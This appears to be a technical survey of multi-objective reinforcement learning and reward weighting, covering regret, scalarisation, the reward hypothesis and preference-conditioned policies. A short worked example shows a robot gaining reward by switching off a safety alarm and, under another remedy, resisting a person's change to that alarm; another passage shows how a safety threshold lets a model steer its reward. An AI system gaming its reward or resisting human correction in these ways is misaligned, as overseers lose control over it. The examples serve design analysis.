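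The learned rule made sense, since no batteries were left in 93% of the states where the network gave nearly all the weight to achievement. It beat the simple battery rule by only 0.44 steps. Its larger lead over fixed weights is partly due to how the frozen policy was trained. That policy had learned to stop by asking for help, which avoids the penalty but shortens the game, and fixed weights provided no incentive to do otherwise.

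The agent trained directly on survival probably played perfectly. The first charge lasts 6 steps and each battery adds at most 5, so with an average of two batteries per game, the maximum average game length is 16 steps. If the designer only wants survival, learning the weights is unnecessary. The agent with learned weights collected far more fruit, but its second network received no reward for this. The fruit was a side effect of the frozen policy, and a designer who wants it should include it in the higher goal. A harder version with a third objective, safety, gave a similar result. The agent with learned weights lasted 14.81 steps and collected 0.76 fruits, while the direct agent lasted 16.26 steps and collected 0.03.

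### Language models: weights that depend on the prompt

For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, so the problem is still an ordinary single-policy one if a known rule sets the weights from the prompt. An early example is Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training used the safety score for prompts marked as risky and for answers whose safety score was below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, changes the weights more gradually, with a network that uses the prompt to set a weight for each dimension of the reward.

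A threshold on the answer's safety score gives the model some control over which score counts as the reward. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the prompt is not marked as risky. An answer with a safety score of 0.19 receives a reward of 0.19, but one with a safety score of 0.21 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 receives 0.9. Raising the safety score further would not increase the reward.

#### Weights that follow the progress of training

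Other methods change the weights during training according to how well the model is learning each objective. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, measure how much each reward varies within a batch, relative to its average:

$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\text{standard deviation of reward } k}{\text{mean of reward } k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}.$$

The idea is that a model can learn little more from a reward that hardly varies, and that the remaining fluctuations are mostly noise. He and colleagues combined SAW with GRPO and with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. They compared SAW with equal weights and with a method that recalculates the weights from each objective's gradient. They tested tool use with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and summarisation with the smaller model. Another language model scored the summaries for quality and conciseness.

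| Training method | Tool use, 1.5B | Tool use, 3B | Summaries (of 20) | Seconds per step, tool use, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25% | 34.57% | 14.69 | – |
| GRPO, equal weights | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 | 119 |
| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 | 344 |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 | 122 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 | 124 |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 | 357 |
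| GDPO, SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 | 125 |

SAW beat equal weights in all six comparisons and added less than 3% to the training time, while the gradient-based method more than doubled it. But the gains in tool use were small, between 0.08 and 1.04 percentage points. He et al. averaged four evaluations of each model, which does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The summarisation results are also weaker evidence because the same language model provided the scores in training and in evaluation.

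SAW also changes the preference that the model is trained on. Suppose two rewards are either 0 or 1, and the model earns the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Their coefficients of variation are 1/3 and 3, so SAW gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Even if the user cares equally about both, the second reward for the moment counts nine times as much as the first. This may be a good way to learn, but the final policy need not be the best one for equal weights. Users can multiply SAW's weights by their own priorities, but if they gave the first reward twice the priority in this example, the second would still count 4.5 times as much.

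*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the gradient-based method for cases where nobody has stated a preference. The method raises an objective's weight when its gradient is large or points in the same direction as the others. On mathematics problems, using GRPO, it matched the 83.6% accuracy of the best of three fixed weightings and cut the average answer from at least 831 tokens to 650. These figures are averages over a set of good checkpoints from each run, whereas a user would pick only one.

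The choice of weights may not explain the shorter answers. In another experiment in the same paper, with different training settings, a fixed weighting that favoured short and clear answers reached 83.7% accuracy, also with 650 tokens. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains on two other models, which became less accurate whenever their answers got shorter. Adjusting the weights during training cannot remove this conflict, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

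### The rule is a preference too

Even when the situation sets the weights, someone still has to state a preference. They must decide, for example, that tiredness should put safety before speed, or that the weights should serve survival. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* assumes that the rule linking situations to priorities is known or can be inferred from experts' data, and acknowledges that ranking the objectives is an ethical decision as well as a technical one.

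Specifying a rule also takes more information than specifying a single preference. Three objectives have six possible orderings, so with four contexts there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible rules. A user's answers about one context provide no information about another unless the designer assumes some connection between them. Demonstrations have the same limitation, so records of a driver who was always alert cannot show what that driver would want when tired.

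#### When the agent can change its own weights

If the weights depend on the state, an agent that can influence the state can influence its weights. For example, suppose a robot has two objectives, output and safety, with respective weights of 0.2 and 0.8 while an alarm is on and 0.8 and 0.2 while it is off. Working earns (8, 2) per step in either case. The robot can also spend one step switching off the alarm, which earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9.

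| Policy | Total output | Total safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarm on and work | 80 | 20 | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32 |
| Switch it off, then work | 72 | 18 | 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 18 = 61.2 |

Switching off the alarm is worse on both objectives but scores almost twice as much. A dominated policy can never be the best under fixed positive weights, but it can be when the weights depend on the state. A standard algorithm will then find that policy, because it is the correct solution to the robot's scalar problem.

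The problem comes from the scale of the weights. When one set of weights applies everywhere, multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. Here the weights depend on the state, so the scale of one set relative to the other matters. If the designer halves both weights for when the alarm is off, switching it off scores 30.6 and the robot leaves it on. The usual convention that weights add up to 1 does not prevent the problem, since both sets in the example already add up to 1. The designer must also state how a good step in one situation compares with a good step in another.

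Another remedy is to judge the whole future by the weights that apply now, as Wray and colleagues' orderings do with priorities. When the alarm is on, switching it off would then score 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 18 = 28.8, less than the 32 for leaving it alone. However, this remedy can give the robot a reason to resist legitimate changes. Suppose the robot can also work carelessly, earning (10, 0) per step. With the alarm off, it would do so, because careless work scores 8 and careful work 6.8. Under the alarm-on weights, careless work scores only 2 and careful work 3.2. A robot that foresees this would give up as much as 1.2 points per step to stop a person from switching off the alarm.

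Neither problem arises when the agent has no influence over the context. For example, a single submarine is unlikely to affect the price of treasure. The tired driver is a less clear case. Every junction brings another chance of becoming tired, so the choice of route affects which priorities apply later.

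## What fails when the preference is unknown or wrong

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) write in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* that single-policy methods "do not work when preferences are unknown". Their example is a virtual assistant. Someone who asks about the weather may want a detailed answer, while a driver who needs directions wants a short one. A designer who has to fix the balance between detail and brevity before training can't suit both users.

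A single-policy method needs a scalarisation function, because without one the agent has no number to maximise. When the user's preference is unknown, designers in practice guess it or keep a default such as equal weights. Training then goes as smoothly as it would with the right preference and produces the best policy for the guess, which may serve the user less well than a policy trained on their actual preference.

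### Regret

The usual measure of this loss is regret, the utility a user gives up by getting the trained policy instead of the best one for them. If $u$ is the user's utility and $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy,

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi, u) = \max_{\pi} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) - u(\mathbf{V}^{\hat\pi}).$$

For a user who cares about single episodes, the average utility per episode replaces $u(\mathbf{V})$ in both terms.

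Suppose a designer trains the submarine with equal weights, so that it fetches the largest treasure, but the user's true weight on treasure is 0.05. The best trip for this user is to the smallest treasure and scores −0.9. The trained policy scores 0.05 × 124 − 0.95 × 19 = −11.85, so the regret is 10.95. The designer would not see this regret in the training score, which reaches 52.5, the highest possible under equal weights.

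Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, propose two measures for summarising regret across many possible users: the expected utility and the largest utility loss compared with an optimal set of policies.

### Training on the mean weight

A designer who doesn't know the weights may still know roughly how likely each weighting is. If the user's utility is a weighted sum, the average utility of a policy $\pi$ over all these possibilities is

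$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}]\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \bar{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi},$$

because the policy earns the same returns whatever the user's weights turn out to be. The best single policy on average is therefore the one that is optimal for the mean weights $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$, and any standard algorithm can look for it. Its average regret is

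$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\pi}\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}\Big] - \max_{\pi}\, \bar{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}.$$

The value of knowing each user's weights is the average utility when every user gets their own best policy, minus the highest average utility that one policy for everyone can achieve. A designer should give up at most this much utility per user, on average, to learn the weights and train accordingly.

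In Deep Sea Treasure, let the treasure weight be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the best single policy fetches the largest treasure. Users above the switching weight of about 0.128 lose nothing. A user with a weight $w$ below it loses $18 - 141w$, which gives an average regret of

$$\int_0^{18/141} (18 - 141w)\, dw = \frac{18^2}{2 \times 141} \approx 1.15.$$

If the weights were known exactly, the average utility would be 53.65, so not knowing them lowers it by only about 2%. But the entire loss falls on fewer than 13% of users. Their average regret is 9, and a user who gives treasure no weight loses 18.

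The convex version of the map gives a very different result, although the weights are just as uncertain:

| | Original map | Convex map |
|---|---|---|
| Best trip for the mean weight | 124 in 19 steps | 16.1 in 9 steps (tied with 15.1 in 8) |
| Users for whom this trip is best | 87% | 3% |
| Average utility with one policy | 52.5 | 3.55 |
| Average utility with known weights | 53.65 | 6.72 |
| Average regret | 1.15 | 3.17 |
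| Largest regret | 18 | 8 |

On the convex map, knowing the weights would nearly double the average utility, because many trips are optimal for some users and no single policy suits all of them. The original map has only two such trips, and one of them suits most users.

Narrowing the range of weights doesn't always reduce regret. If the designer of the original map learns that the weight is between 0 and 0.25, the mean weight falls to 0.125, just below the switching weight. The best single policy then fetches the smallest treasure, and the average regret rises to 4.22 because the remaining uncertainty is concentrated where it affects the choice of trip.

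Fixing the weights gives an ordinary MDP, as Yang and colleagues note, and its solution is the best policy for exactly those weights. They are therefore wrong to say, of a stated preference, that methods which convert the problem to a single objective "only learn an 'average' policy". The description does fit training on the mean weights, but even then the policy need not be a compromise. On the original map, it goes to one extreme and is exactly right for 87% of users. Yang and colleagues are also right that nobody can tailor the finished policy to a different preference.

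Training on the mean preference fails for many non-linear preferences. Suppose half the users need at least 20 units of treasure, the other half need 124, and everyone wants the shortest trip that meets their requirement. The mean requirement is 72 units, and a submarine trained to meet it fetches the treasure worth 74. That treasure is too small for the second group, and reaching it takes four steps more than the first group needs. A trip to the largest treasure would at least have met everyone's requirement.

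### Wrong weights and wrong formulas

A small error in the weights can cause only a small regret, provided the utility really is a weighted sum. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the user's weights, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ the weights in training, $\mathbf{V}^*$ the value of the user's best policy and $\hat{\mathbf{V}}$ the value of the trained one. The trained policy is optimal under $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, so $\hat{\mathbf{w}}\cdot(\mathbf{V}^* - \hat{\mathbf{V}})$ can't be positive. Subtracting it from the regret gives an upper bound:

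$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{V}^* - \hat{\mathbf{V}}) \;\le\; (\mathbf{w} - \hat{\mathbf{w}})\cdot(\mathbf{V}^* - \hat{\mathbf{V}}).$$

In Deep Sea Treasure, the regret is at most 141 times the error in the treasure weight. A user with a true weight of 0.12 who gets a policy trained at 0.135 receives 124 units of treasure instead of 1, and waits 18 steps longer for it. The regret is only 1.08, because the two trips are nearly equally good for this user. A jump in behaviour therefore doesn't prove the user has lost much. If the user finds one of the two trips far better than the other, the formula is probably wrong.

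Jumps in the results make weights hard to tune. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a designer who can't double a power station's average output simply by doubling the reward for power. In Deep Sea Treasure, a designer adjusting the weights sees identical results over several training runs, then a sudden change.

With the wrong formula, regret remains whatever weights the designer sets. Suppose a user makes single trips and judges each by the larger of its two shortfalls, with both objectives rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The best trip fetches the treasure worth 50 and has a larger shortfall of 0.722. A weighted sum leads to one of the extremes, where the larger shortfall is 1, so the regret is 0.278 at every weighting. This user will complain about too little treasure, and when the designer raises the treasure weight, will complain about the long wait. If the same person complains in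 both directions and no result in between is acceptable, that is a sign that the designer should change the formula.

### Preferences that change and users who disagree

A user's preference can change after training. *PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2024) lists changing requirements as one of two problems with single-policy methods, along with preferences that may be too abstract to quantify accurately. If a user's treasure weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the trained submarine still fetches the largest treasure, and the user loses 10.95 on every trip until someone retrains it. If the submarine makes one trip a day and it takes ten days to notice the problem and retrain, the total loss is 109.5. That loss may be acceptable if the preference changes once a year, but not if it changes every fortnight.

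The system's logged reward stays at 52.5 per trip after the change because it is still calculated with the old weights. The designer has to look for other signs of the change, such as users overriding the system or no longer using it.

Disagreement between users is harder to handle, because retraining for one person makes the policy worse for another. Suppose two people share a submarine, one with a treasure weight of 0.05 and the other with 0.5. Training on the mean weight, 0.275, sends the submarine to the largest treasure. The first person then loses 10.95 and the second loses nothing. If the submarine went to the smallest treasure, the second person would lose 52.5, so the largest treasure seems better on average.

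Both people's utilities can also be measured in units of treasure, by dividing each person's scores by their own treasure weight. This doesn't change how either person ranks the trips, but the first person's loss from the long trip becomes 10.95/0.05 = 219, and the second person's loss from the short trip becomes 52.5/0.5 = 105. The short trip, to the smallest treasure, now has the lower average loss. The convention that weights add up to 1 therefore affects how much each person's preferences count in the average. The average regrets on the two maps above depend on the same convention, so they are meaningful only if utilities on that scale are comparable between users.

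Engineers have no special authority to settle such questions. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that the engineers of a self-driving car are most likely neither ethicists nor legal experts, and may not bear the final responsibility for its use. When users' preferences conflict, different users make opposite complaints. The average satisfaction score can hide this conflict, so designers need to look at each group's results.

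### The wet clutch

An engineer can set a preference almost without noticing, as the control of wet clutches shows. A wet clutch, found in tractors and other heavy vehicles, has friction plates immersed in oil. A piston presses the plates together so that the engine can drive the wheels. Moving the piston slowly engages the clutch smoothly but takes a long time, while moving it fast jerks the vehicle and may damage the clutch. No sensor measures the piston's position, which makes conventional control difficult.

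Early experiments by Gagliolo, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, in *Policy search reinforcement learning for automatic wet clutch engagement*, used a simulation of the piston's movement up to the moment it touches the plates. If this happens at time $t$ and piston speed $v$, the return is

$$R = \gamma^t\, \frac{c}{v + c}, \qquad c = 0.001.$$

The fraction rewards gentle contact, and the discount factor $\gamma$ rewards early contact. After trying higher values, the researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.5 as a good compromise between speed and smoothness. All 25 training runs then reached similar speeds and engagement times.

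The discount factor works as a weight here, because the logarithm of the return is $-t\ln(1/\gamma) + \ln\frac{c}{v+c}$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, waiting one more second is worthwhile if it reduces the piston speed from 0.003 to below 0.001. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the speed only has to fall below 0.0026. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) argues that discount factors should in general count as part of the user's utility, since the environment doesn't determine them and users rarely see their effect.

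*Improving wet clutch engagement with reinforcement learning* (Van Vaerenbergh, Rodríguez et al., 2012) learned a control signal in simulation, transferred it to a real clutch, and then improved it using a different reward based on measured torque loss. *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods* (Brys, Van Moffaert et al., 2013) compared several scalarisation functions on the same task, examined the range of trade-offs each could reach, and used a simple search to explore their parameters. Hayes and colleagues report that the 2012 results were acceptable but that some of the 2013 policies were better.

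The comparison shows that a better policy may exist even when one hand-made reward gives a good result. It is weaker evidence against single-policy methods in general, because each run in the 2013 study still optimised one scalar, and the study's advantage came from trying many of them. A later policy is better for every driver if it is both faster and smoother, but only for some drivers if it is faster and rougher.

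In *Multi-Objective X-Armed Bandits*, Van Moffaert, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues exhaustively swept the control signal's settings and found only eight Pareto-optimal policies, because small changes in the settings greatly changed the clutch's behaviour. An engineer who inspects one acceptable policy therefore learns little about policies with similar settings.

### Five objections to hand-tuned rewards

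Hayes and colleagues use the clutch to support a general case against tuning rewards by hand. They raise five objections:

- The search is partly blind. The engineer stops at the first acceptable policy, which can be arbitrarily far from the best one.
- It puts the decision in the wrong hands. An engineer who sets the rewards for a reservoir is guessing at a government's preferences, and also at how the rewards will affect behaviour.
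- It makes the agent's choices hard to explain. If a robot breaks a vase, a single value function can report only that swerving would have reduced the score by 3.451.
- Additive scalar rewards can't express every preference.
- People change their minds, and the agent then needs new training.

Some of these problems have remedies that still produce a single policy. A systematic search over weights makes tuning rely less on guesswork, and a government can state the weights itself. For the robot, separate value estimates for each objective would be enough. They might show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or weighed it too heavily against the vase. Preferences that additive rewards can't express need one of the special training methods, several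 of which also learn a single policy.

The remaining objection to single policies themselves is that preferences can change. The question of who decides is also only partly settled, because a government that states weights before training must do so without seeing the outcomes.

### Is one reward always enough?

The opposing view is that a single reward can express any goal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended a related position in *Reward is Enough* (2021), arguing that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. Vamplew and colleagues quote their claim that one number can capture weighted objectives, a balance between early and late rewards, and a preference for or against risk. Silver and his co-authors regard multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases, and prefer a general method that also covers them.

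Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the underlying reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. An ordinary reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

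1. Completeness: the user can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
2. Transitivity: a user who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the user prefers.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

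The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced. They guarantee a utility for each whole history, and the fifth makes it possible to split that utility into rewards for single steps:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front of it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, a 2025 paper, treats the hypothesis as settled by this theorem.

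A weighted sum satisfies all five axioms, but some other reasonable preferences don't. Suppose a user wants an average of at least 20 units of treasure and then the shortest possible trips. This user prefers 24 units in 13 steps to 1 unit in one step, because 1 unit is too little. If each option is mixed half and half with the trip to the largest treasure, the first mixture averages 74 units in 16 steps and the second 62.5 units in 10. Both mixtures now meet the minimum, so the user prefers the second because it is faster. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that constrained problems can violate this axiom.

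A deadline violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a trip is worth 1 if it brings back 50 units within 15 steps, and 0 otherwise. An extra step of open water leaves a successful ten-step trip worth 1 but makes a successful 15-step trip worth 0, so no single factor for that step can describe both cases. Bowling and colleagues mention a similar violation by a risk-averse agent, and note that adding information to the state can overcome it. For the submarine, a step counter does this. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points to newer work along these lines that lets an agent pursue goals such as keeping a total within a range.

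Completeness is the axiom most relevant to unknown preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject incomparable goals. A committee that can't rank a train line against a view has an incomplete preference, which no reward can represent. But a user whose preference is complete may still be unable to state it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing it, but the algorithm needs the preference as input.

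#### The reply to Silver

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward may be enough for abilities such as imitation, but reject it as a general account of intelligence. They argue that weighted sums miss some solutions and that no scalar can represent a strict order of priority. They also argue that methods for vector rewards are more general than scalar methods, because a scalar reward is a vector with one entry.

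A weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority in a small problem. Among the ten direct trips in Deep Sea Treasure, trip lengths differ by at most 18 steps and treasures by at least 1 unit, so any treasure weight above 18/19 ranks the trips in the same order as a user who always puts treasure first. No weighted sum can represent a strict priority once lotteries allow arbitrarily small differences in average treasure.

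Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology. Animals pursue food, water and safety through separate systems, and although the brain may convert these to something like a common scale, the weight on each changes with hunger and thirst. This is weak evidence against scalar rewards, because if the weights depend on the animal's state through a known rule, the problem is still an ordinary scalar one. It does suggest that such a reward would be hard to write down. Vamplew and colleagues point out that describing a squirrel's behaviour as maximising "survival" wouldn't help anyone build a reward that produces that behaviour.

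The case for learning about each objective separately is most convincing when the user's preferences are unknown or likely to change. An agent that learns this way, and about many possible preferences at once, can adapt almost immediately when its user's wishes change, but one that has only observed a single combined reward has no basis for doing so. Another argument concerns safety, because an agent that single-mindedly maximises a badly chosen reward may do serious harm.

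An agent with vector rewards still needs a single ranking of policies to choose one, and as Roijers and colleagues argue, that choice applies a scalarisation function, even if only implicitly in the user's mind. For a designer, the practical disagreement is about whether to fix the function before training or choose after seeing the outcomes.

### Checks before deployment

A designer who does fix the preference first can still catch many errors before anyone uses the policy. The easiest check is to report the return on each objective, so that the user can object to a long wait that a combined score would hide. The designer should also report the spread of outcomes, because a good average could come from a coin toss between the smallest and the largest treasure. Anyone can then use the average returns to calculate the policy's score under other weights without further training.

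The next check is to retrain at nearby weights. If the same policy is optimal at two weightings, it is optimal at every weighting between them. Its lead over any alternative changes linearly with the weights, so a lead that isn't negative at either end can't be negative in the middle. If a designer knows only that the treasure weight is between 0.3 and 0.6, and training at both values produces the same trip, the designer doesn't need to know the exact weight.

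If the two runs give different policies, they still limit the possible regret. The best achievable score is a convex function of the weights, so between two weightings it never rises above the straight line joining the best scores at each end. Suppose the designer trains at treasure weights of 0.1 and 0.5, where the best scores are −0.8 and 52.5. At a weight of 0.2, the line is at 12.5. The trip to the largest treasure scores 9.6 there, so its regret is at most 2.9. (It is in fact zero.)

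These guarantees assume that training finds the best policy. With neural networks, the designer should repeat each run with the same preference weights to measure how much the results vary by chance. The designer should also test the parameters of other scalarisation functions, for example by slightly raising a threshold or changing a reference point.

Finally, users should see real outcomes and choose between them. The 2024 paper by Vamplew and colleagues describes a mining company that can carry on as usual or divert its workers to risky exploration, which might break its delivery contracts. The managers know the contractual penalty but can't put a figure on the damage to the company's reputation. Suppose normal work earns 100, and exploration earns 130 on average but breaks a contract half the time, with a penalty of 20. If $h$ is the cost of the lost reputation, exploration is better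 when

$$130 - 0.5\,(20 + h) > 100, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h < 40.$$

A designer could train one policy with a low value of $h$ and another with a high one, then show the managers both results. One policy averages 120 after penalties but breaks a contract half the time, while the other earns a steady 100 and breaks none. The managers can choose between them without estimating $h$.

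## What to do when the preference cannot be fixed in advance

A designer who cannot fix the preference before training can prepare several behaviours and choose among them later. They can repeat a single-policy method with many different weights, learn a set of policies in one run, or train one preference-conditioned policy, which is a network that takes the weights as an input.

| Approach | Main cost | When the preference changes |
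|---|---|---|
| Repeated single-policy training | A full training run for each weighting | The user switches to another stored policy |
| A set of policies in one run | Memory and computation that grow with the set | The user picks another policy from the set |
| One preference-conditioned policy | Harder training, with no guarantee that behaviour follows the weights | The user enters new weights |

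### Repeating a single-policy method

The obvious plan is to train at evenly spaced weights. If the weights of $d$ objectives add up to 1 and move in steps of $1/n$, the number of settings is

$$\binom{n+d-1}{d-1}.$$

| Objectives | Settings in steps of 0.1 | Settings in steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 66 | 231 |
| 4 | 286 | 1,771 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 53,130 |
| 9 | 43,758 | 3,108,105 |

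In *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lynch and Agapitos call weights fixed in advance inefficient because of this growth. An even grid of weights also wastes runs. In the original Deep Sea Treasure without discounting, nine of the 11 runs produce the same trip to the largest treasure. On the convex map, the same 11 weightings find only six of the nine policies that a convex coverage set needs.

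Optimistic linear support (OLS) uses earlier results to choose the next weight. It first trains at the extreme weights. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, putting all the weight on time gives the value (1, −1), and putting it all on treasure gives (124, −19) if the submarine takes a direct route. These two policies tie at a treasure weight of about 0.128, called a corner weight because the graph of the best score found so far has a corner there. OLS trains at this weight next, finds no better policy, and stops after three runs with a complete convex coverage set.

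Checking the corner weights is enough. Between neighbouring corners, the best score found so far follows a straight line, while the best achievable score is a convex function that never falls below that line. The gap between them is therefore also convex, and a convex function on an interval is always largest at one end. A theorem by Roijers (2016) uses this idea to show that some corner weight always offers the largest possible improvement, and *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to select training weights. If no corner offers any improvement, the set is complete.

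When there are several corners, OLS picks the one with the largest optimistic estimate of improvement. In the example, the best scores at the two extremes are −1 and 124, and the straight line between them reaches 15.0 at the corner. The best policy found so far scores −0.7 there, so training could improve the score by at most 15.7. OLS stops when every estimate is below a threshold set by the designer. On the convex map, a complete search takes 17 runs, nine to find the policies and eight to confirm the corners. The search takes six more runs than the even grid, but it finds all nine policies.

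The guarantee requires every run to find the best policy for its weights. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, Assael et al., 2016) combines OLS with deep Q-learning, which estimates Q-values with a neural network and may not find the best policy. The estimates of improvement are then only a heuristic. If an early run does badly, OLS may underestimate the possible gain at a corner weight and skip it. Mossalam and colleagues saved time by starting each run from the network trained at the nearest earlier weight. In Deep Sea Treasure, the most stable version copied every layer except the last, which it reset at random to keep the new run from getting stuck in the old policy.

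*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses the same approach with a newer training algorithm. However, Yang and colleagues describe finding the corners as computationally intractable with more than three objectives. Shi and colleagues instead divide the weights into regions, train one preference-conditioned policy for each, and use simple linear models to predict how far each objective would improve after more training at a given weighting. The algorithm adds a bonus for uncertain predictions, then trains at the weights that should increase the hypervolume most. Because it selects weights by hypervolume rather than by a particular user's utility, it can spend time on trade-offs that nobody wants.

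### Learning a set of policies in one run

Some algorithms store a set of value vectors for each action instead of a single Q-value. To update the set, the agent takes every vector available from the next state, adds the reward to each, and discards any vector that another dominates. For the starting state of Deep Sea Treasure, the sets eventually contain one vector for each of the ten direct trips. The user picks one, and the agent follows the actions that lead to it.

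These sets can include treasures that no weighted sum selects, so they also serve users with other kinds of preference, but their size is a disadvantage. If an action can lead to either of two states, with ten vectors in each, the agent must consider 100 combinations, because it can plan a different continuation for each state. Pareto Q-learning was too large to run on Shah and Jeewa's second problem. Mossalam and colleagues saw no clear way to extend the approach to deep Q-networks.

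### One network for every weighting

A preference-conditioned policy replaces the stored set with a single network. In envelope Q-learning, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019, this network outputs a Q-value for each combination of action and objective, which makes eight values in Deep Sea Treasure. Given preference weights $\mathbf{w}$, the agent takes the action with the highest $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$.

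During training, the agent draws random weights for each episode and stores the reward vectors it receives. These vectors don't depend on the weights, so the agent can replay the same experience under many different preferences.

#### Borrowing from other preferences

The ordinary update for such a network uses one weighting throughout. For weights $\mathbf{w}$, the target is

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w}).$$

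Envelope Q-learning also searches over what the network has learned for other weights:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\mathbf{w}'}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w}').$$

The current user's weights $\mathbf{w}$ still do the scoring, but the behaviour can come from any weights $\mathbf{w}'$.

Suppose the submarine has moved seven squares to the right along the surface. For a treasure weight of 0.5, the network has learned only the route down to the treasure worth 50, seven steps away. For a weight of 0.9, it has learned the route to the largest treasure, worth 124 and 12 steps away. With equal weights and no discounting, the first route (50, −7) scores 21.5 and the second (124, −12) scores 56. The envelope update immediately uses the second route's value for a weight of 0.5, while with the ordinary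 update the network has to learn that value separately for that weight.

Borrowing is legitimate because a value vector describes what a behaviour earns, which does not depend on the user's preference. In practice, the algorithm searches only a random sample of weights. Comparing more estimates increases the risk of picking one that is too high by chance.

Yang and colleagues prove that the exact update converges. They measure the distance between two Q-functions by the largest difference in weighted score over all states, actions and weights, and show that each update multiplies this distance by at most $\gamma$. At a discount factor of 0.9, 22 updates therefore reduce the error by at least 90%. The weighted scores converge to the best achievable for all weights, although the vectors may differ where policies tie.

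The proof doesn't cover neural network errors. It also doesn't show that borrowing speeds up learning, because the ordinary update has the same guaranteed convergence rate for each fixed weighting. The evidence for faster learning comes from experiments.

#### Inferring a hidden preference

Yang and colleagues also considered a user who cannot state any weights but can score whole episodes. The trained network stays fixed while the agent draws weights from a bell-shaped distribution, acts on them, and moves the distribution's centre towards weights that earn higher scores. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, two episodes would be enough, because the network has only two useful behaviours to try.

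One test used a tree whose fruits contain six nutrients, with a hidden preference for one of them. After 15 episodes, the agent put a weight between 0.75 and 0.96 on the right nutrient. The results were weaker in five versions of the video game Super Mario, each rewarding a single objective. After 100 episodes, the largest weight was on the right objective in only three of the five. In the version that rewarded defeating enemies, for example, the agent gave coins a weight of 0.39 and enemies a weight of 0.23.

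#### The results from 2019

Abels, Roijers and colleagues had already trained a conditioned network with the ordinary update in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to perform well while the preference weights changed. Each experience trained the network on both the current weights and a randomly chosen earlier set, so that it learned the new preference without forgetting old ones. A special memory kept whole episodes with varied returns, because experience gathered under one preference may be of little use for another.

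They tested the network in Minecart, a game in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and uses fuel. The weights either jumped every 50,000 steps or moved steadily to a new target over ten episodes. The table shows average regret per episode with the special memory.

| Method | Occasional jumps | Constant change |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained only on the current weights | 0.285 | 0.430 |
| A separate network for each useful policy | 0.191 | 0.746 |
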